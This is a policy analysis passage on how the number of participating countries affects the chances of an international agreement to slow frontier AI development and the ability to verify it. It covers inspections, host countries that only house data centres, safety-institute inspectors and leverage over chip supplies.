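An agreement between two countries requires trust between one pair of governments, while an agreement among ten involves 45 pairs. If each government had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a slowdown, independently of the others, two would both accept 81 per cent of the time, but all ten would accept only 35 per cent of the time. This calculation is simplified, because real governments influence each other and an agreement might survive without a country whose developer was far behind. An international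 agency would make it easier to check compliance, because each country would deal with the agency instead of with nine others.

The difficulty of verification depends on whether the extra host countries have their own frontier developers. Suppose there are ten hosts, and all but the United States and China only house data centres for American developers. The United States and China could still bind every frontier developer, and the other eight would only have to let inspectors in. Norway might find it politically easier than Texas to admit an international team, although the US government would want a say in who saw the machines. If each of the eight had its own frontier developer, any of them could refuse the agreement or cheat on it, and inspectors would have eight more companies to understand.

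A slowdown is probably easier to agree on and verify when few governments control the developers. But the rest of the world then depends on two governments that may not want a slowdown, and as of 2026 neither had agreed to limit its own developers. Another host could press them to slow down only if its own developer were strong enough to matter, and by then it would have its own lead to protect.

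Countries can help with verification without developing frontier AI themselves. Most members of the international network of AI safety institutes have no frontier developer, but their staff could serve as inspectors who work for neither the US nor the Chinese government. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could make chip supplies conditional on access for those inspectors, if they were willing to risk a dispute with the United States.
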